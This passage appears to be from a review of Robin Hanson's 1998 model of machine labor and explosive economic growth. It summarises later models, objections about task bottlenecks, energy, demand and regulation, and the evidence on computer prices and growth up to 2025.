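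Critics of Barnett's article replied that AI is better understood as capital than as extra labor. They argued that power looms and trains also replaced workers, yet wages rose, and that people could move into directing AI workers or owning businesses run by them. This is a good reason to expect wages to rise while machines still need people. But it doesn't apply to machines that can also direct AI workers, which is the case Barnett has in mind, and the income people would get from owning businesses is not a wage.

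Barnett's case is weaker on how much land matters. In his production function, if labor and capital grow by the same factor and technology stands still, wages are divided by that factor raised to the power of land's share. To cut wages by 90%, labor and capital would have to grow 10²⁰-fold with a 5% land share, or about 22,000-fold with Hanson's 23%. For scarce land alone to cause a wage crash, land and energy would have to become much more important than they are now. Trammell and Korinek show that this would happen if natural resources were gross complements to everything else, because the resources' share of output would rise toward one. They consider such a hard limit unlikely in the foreseeable future.

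Barnett is optimistic about human welfare despite his forecast for wages, because people could live on investments, government support and charity. But he says they might lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution, and would then be unable to earn a living by working.

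## Later growth models, objections and the evidence so far

Hanson's paper has had a small influence on later work about AI and growth. Erdil and Besiroglu cite it as an early attempt to put numbers on the question, although they give the later growth rate as 40% a year instead of 45%. Davidson gives the 45% figure and bases one of his models on the paper. Trammell and Korinek use Hanson's fixed factor to stop growth from accelerating forever, and they credit Hanson and a 2023 work by Sasaki with the point that rising wages eventually make even very costly machine workers profitable. Economists have made the same point about ordinary automation since at least 1962. Trammell and Korinek conclude that fast growth is likely at some point, whether or not current data show any sign of it.

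### Hanson's model without cheaper computers

In Trammell and Korinek's version, where land has a 5% share of output, automation makes steady growth about 13 times as fast. This is close to Hanson's tenfold increase, but here the whole speedup comes from land's small share, and computers do not get cheaper at a separate rate.

In Davidson's version, much of the gain in growth comes after machines have taken over half of labor's tasks. He also leaves out the special fall in computer prices, and lets machines take over a fraction of labor's tasks. If capital starts with a 40% share, labor with 50% and natural resources with 10%, steady growth is 0.67 times the rate at which technology improves. It rises to 1.9 times that rate when machines do half of labor's tasks, 5.7 times when they do nine tenths, and 9 times when they do all of them.

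### When growth also pays for research

Most of Davidson's models go beyond Hanson's main one by making technology depend on output. He argues that for most of history, new ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas, so growth sped up over thousands of years. From about 1880, people in richer countries began having fewer children as incomes rose. This broke the feedback loop, and growth in the leading economies has been roughly steady since. Machine workers would restore the loop, because an economy could turn extra output into extra researchers.

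Whether growth then accelerates depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Let k be capital's share in producing goods, r its share in producing ideas, and A the level of technology. If labor and land are fixed and capital keeps pace with output, capital grows in proportion to A^(1/(1 − k)). The growth rate of technology is proportional to

capital^r / A^d

where d measures how much harder research becomes as technology advances. Substituting for capital gives A^(r/(1 − k) − d), so growth accelerates if

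r / (1 − k) > d

Davidson uses US data on research spending and productivity to set d at about 3. With capital's share at 0.4 in both activities, the left side is 0.67, so growth does not accelerate. It would accelerate if both shares passed 0.75. Full automation with a 10% share for natural resources gives 9, well above the threshold of 3. Hanson's more cautious total of 0.77, applied to both activities, gives 3.3, only just above it.

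Automating research while people still produce the goods has a weaker effect. Trammell and Korinek use an estimate that a 1% increase in research effort eventually raises technology by about a third of a percent. In that case, automating research raises long-run growth in technology from a third of the population growth rate to half of it, after a temporary burst. But estimates differ greatly between fields. The same 1% increase raises technology by about 5% in semiconductors and by more than 1% in software. If the increase in technology is more than 1%, automated research could cause explosive growth on its own.

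Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, connect these fields in a network. Progress in one field makes research in others more productive, which creates a technological feedback loop. Higher output also pays for more research, which creates an economic one. Growth explodes if the two loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of research. In money terms, the condition is that a dollar spent on running AI must ultimately return more than a dollar of output, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that output becomes infinite within six years if AI fully automates software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors.

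The six years depend on software research being fully automated, and on what happens when the number of researchers explodes. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* challenges the usual assumption that each doubling of researchers speeds progress by the same proportion. Extra researchers, human or machine, help only if they can divide the work into useful pieces, do them at the same time and combine the results. The article still predicts a technological explosion, but argues that this constraint weakens the usual evidence for one. The dispute does not affect Hanson's 45%, because technology in his main model improves on a fixed schedule regardless of the number of researchers.

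### When a few tasks hold back the rest

Hanson's result is more vulnerable to the objection that jobs may not substitute for one another as easily as he assumes. His model combines jobs with an elasticity of substitution of exactly one, so more work in one job can always make up for less in another. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones study an economy where the elasticity is below one, so the least productive tasks limit total output.

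Take an elasticity of one half. If machines do a fraction b of the tasks, using capital K, and people do the rest, using labor L, output is

Y = A / (b²/K + (1 − b)²/L)

Suppose machines do half the tasks and the economy starts with equal amounts of capital and labor. If capital then grows 100-fold, output slightly less than doubles, and no amount of capital could more than double it. With Hanson's elasticity of one, the same increase in capital would multiply output by ten.

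This matters most for Hanson's exception for human services. When people keep a share of 0.05, his formula gives steady growth of 31%. If those services were gross complements to everything else, their share would rise above 0.05 as other goods became cheap, and growth would eventually slow to the rate at which human services could expand. Aghion and colleagues construct a case in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, yet growth stays steady and labor still earns about two thirds of income.

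Existing estimates favor the objection. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor in the United States. But these estimates measure how easily today's machines replace today's workers, and the elasticity between tasks in a largely automated economy could be different.

Full automation removes the human bottleneck. Once machines can do every task, investors can expand all of them together, and output grows in proportion to capital even if the tasks are strong complements. But Aghion and colleagues point out that another bottleneck could take its place. Economic growth has not accelerated since the Second World War, even though computing speed has increased by a factor of about 10¹¹. Over the same period, power plants have become only modestly more efficient, and thermodynamics limits how efficient they can be.

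The same problem could arise in Hanson's fully automated economy. Suppose machine labor and ordinary capital are gross complements and their combined share stays at 0.77. As machine labor gets cheaper, its part of that share shrinks, and factories and other equipment, whose price does not fall, increasingly limit output. Growth then drifts from 45% back toward 1% / 0.23, or 4.3%, the rate his formula gives if computers never get cheaper. If natural resources had a share of only 5%, growth would drift toward 20%. The elasticity of one therefore matters even after full automation, because it lets falling computer prices keep raising output at the same rate.

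Partial automation could still cause a surge in growth. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how far output rises if machines make some tasks almost free and people move into the others. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half and people still do a tenth of the tasks, output rises 100-fold. Even spread over 17 years, that would mean average growth of 30% a year. If people still do a quarter of the tasks, output rises 16-fold, and the increase would have to happen within about ten and a half years to reach the same average.

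These figures are upper limits because they assume practically unlimited machine input. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most about 100 million simulated workers. They consider this argument weaker than the ones based on full automation, partly because nobody knows what fraction of tasks would remain unautomated.

### Demand, delays and regulation

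The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) criticizes Davidson, and Erdil and Besiroglu, for relying on models in which a small change to one exponent can make the difference between fading growth and infinite output. This criticism mostly does not apply to Hanson's main example, whose shares add up to 0.77. The article's second objection is that growth might not continue without enough human buyers. People have only 24 hours a day to enjoy what they own, and if owners of capital spent all their income on more capital, production would grow faster than consumption and profits would collapse.

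In Hanson's model, consumption grows as fast as output, but people might not keep wanting more at that pace. Trammell and Korinek find that saving would fall enough to stop growth from accelerating only if people became much less willing to postpone consumption as they got richer. Hanson rules out such a change by assuming a constant interest rate under steady growth. The Foundation for American Innovation article predicts a temporary, possibly dramatic speedup from AI, and describes sustained growth of 30% as hard to imagine.

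If every machine took two years to build, steady growth in Hanson's model would still be 45%. Investors would demand a higher return to cover the wait, but the delay would raise that return by the same factor in every year, so capital would still grow as fast as output. The delay would reduce the amount of capital and lengthen the transition.

A resource shortage would be a more serious problem. Trammell and Korinek doubt that natural resources will impose a hard limit soon, partly because sunlight delivers energy to the Earth's surface more than 5,000 times as fast as humanity uses it. That margin is large at today's growth rates, but at 45% a year, with energy use rising in step with output, it would last only about 19 years. Growth at Hanson's rate could continue longer only if each unit of output required less and less energy or people found other energy sources.

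Davidson lists further obstacles, including the transport of materials, physical experiments and the time people need to adapt. He answers that some businesses already grow by 30% a year under human managers, that biological populations can grow faster, and that the rewards for removing obstacles would be enormous. He thinks there is a less than 50% chance that some bottleneck prevents 30% growth, though he says he has spent little time on the question. Businesses and biological populations grow by drawing on a much larger world, so they are weak evidence about the world economy.

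Governments could also slow the change by restricting large training runs, limiting the use of copyrighted data or requiring human supervision in courts and hospitals. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth. They expect it to resemble nuclear arms control, which has been imperfect because countries gain so much by evading it. Britain banned the export of key industrial machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers often got both out from the 1780s to the 1840s, and Britain eventually repealed the bans as futile.

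Davidson argues that a single permissive country would be enough. But its growth would take time to affect the world figures. If a country with a tenth of world output grew at 45% while the rest grew at 3%, world growth would take about six years to reach 30%. During that time, other governments could copy the policy or oppose it.

### Computer prices and the missing software

Hanson's assumption that computer prices halve every two years was somewhat optimistic for AI hardware. Erdil and Besiroglu use a halving time of about two and a half years. In Hanson's formulas, this lowers growth before the threshold from 4.3% to 4.0% and growth after it from 45% to 37%, which is still explosive.

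Better software could make machine work cheaper much faster than better chips do. Trammell and Korinek cite a review by Eth and Davidson finding that the computation needed for many AI abilities has roughly halved each year. Combined with falling hardware prices, that would halve the cost of a given ability about every eight and a half months. Hanson's formula would then give 118% growth if computation were the whole cost of a machine worker and the trend continued after full automation, but neither assumption is safe. Many jobs also need a robot body, and Erdil and Besiroglu put the cost of an industrial spot-welding robot at about $100,000.

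They also estimate the cost of computing for a machine worker. The human brain performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, and hardware and electricity for that much computation cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices. In the earlier example of a $40,000 wage, a machine worker was worth building once it cost less than $89,600. By this estimate, the hardware was already cheap enough in 2023, but there was no software that could do the job.

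The estimate is very uncertain. If the brain performs ten times as many operations, the cost is $150,000, and the hardware would not yet have reached the threshold. Erdil and Besiroglu also leave out the effect of demand on chip prices, which could be large if investors suddenly wanted hundreds of millions of machine workers. Still, the result exposes a weakness in Hanson's treatment of machine intelligence as a matter of computer prices, because cheap hardware may be necessary for machine workers without determining when they arrive.

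Trammell and Korinek report that the total computing power of Nvidia chips, the main processors for AI, has doubled about every ten months for six years. In Hanson's model, the stock of ordinary computers doubles every 21 months before the threshold, and machine labor doubles every ten months after it. Nvidia's growth matches the later rate, but this does not mean that the economy has crossed the threshold, because Nvidia chips started from a small base and information processing equipment still takes less than 2% of US output. With software as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers. If the stock kept doubling at the same pace, in about three and a half years it could run 165 million, as many as there are workers in the US labor force.

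### The projection for 2025

Hanson's paper cites a median projection that the world economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025. His own figure of 18 months falls within that range, but the 2025 date does not come from his growth equations.

In a separate paper from 2000, which Davidson summarizes, Hanson described the history of world output as a series of steady growth rates, with jumps at the start of farming and again around the Industrial Revolution. Extending the pattern, he tentatively projected another jump by 2100, to an economy that doubles every two weeks or faster. In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, about a society of uploads, the economy doubles every month. For the 1998 formula to produce growth that fast, the three shares would have to add up to about 0.99 instead of 0.77.

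Davidson warns that two or three past jumps are too few to show when the next will come. The forecast also depends on which curve is fitted to past growth. David Roodman's model, in which growth accelerates smoothly instead of jumping, gives 2043 as the median first year of explosive growth, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065. But the model predicts faster growth since 1960 than occurred.

The shift to faster growth had not happened by 2025. When Davidson wrote in 2021, world output was growing by about 3% a year, which doubles it every 23 years. Trammell and Korinek find no rise in growth since. They rely on tests by the economist William Nordhaus, which one of the pair has updated to 2025. The updated tests show that capital's share of income has risen only modestly and that information technology is not rapidly taking over the capital stock.

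If a projection's median date passes without the predicted event, that is weak evidence against the projection, since a median leaves half the probability for later dates. It is even weaker evidence against the growth model, which gives no date. The time until machine workers become worthwhile depends on how overpriced they are at the start, which Hanson never estimates. At his rates, a machine worker that cost a thousand times too much in 1998 would have become worthwhile around 2016. Each further factor of ten adds about six years, so a hundredfold error in the starting cost moves the date by about twelve years.

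Hanson's simplest model also predicts steady growth before the threshold, so under that model there would be no warning. Under his model of gradual automation there should be some, because growth rises and labor's share of income falls as machines take over more jobs. Davidson sees the lack of such signs as a reason to doubt that explosive growth will happen by about 2041. Trammell and Korinek reply that if AI first automates its own research, economic data might show very little until shortly before the change. They note that the length of tasks AI systems can complete has been doubling about every seven months, according to the research group METR, while measured productivity gains from language models have so far been modest.
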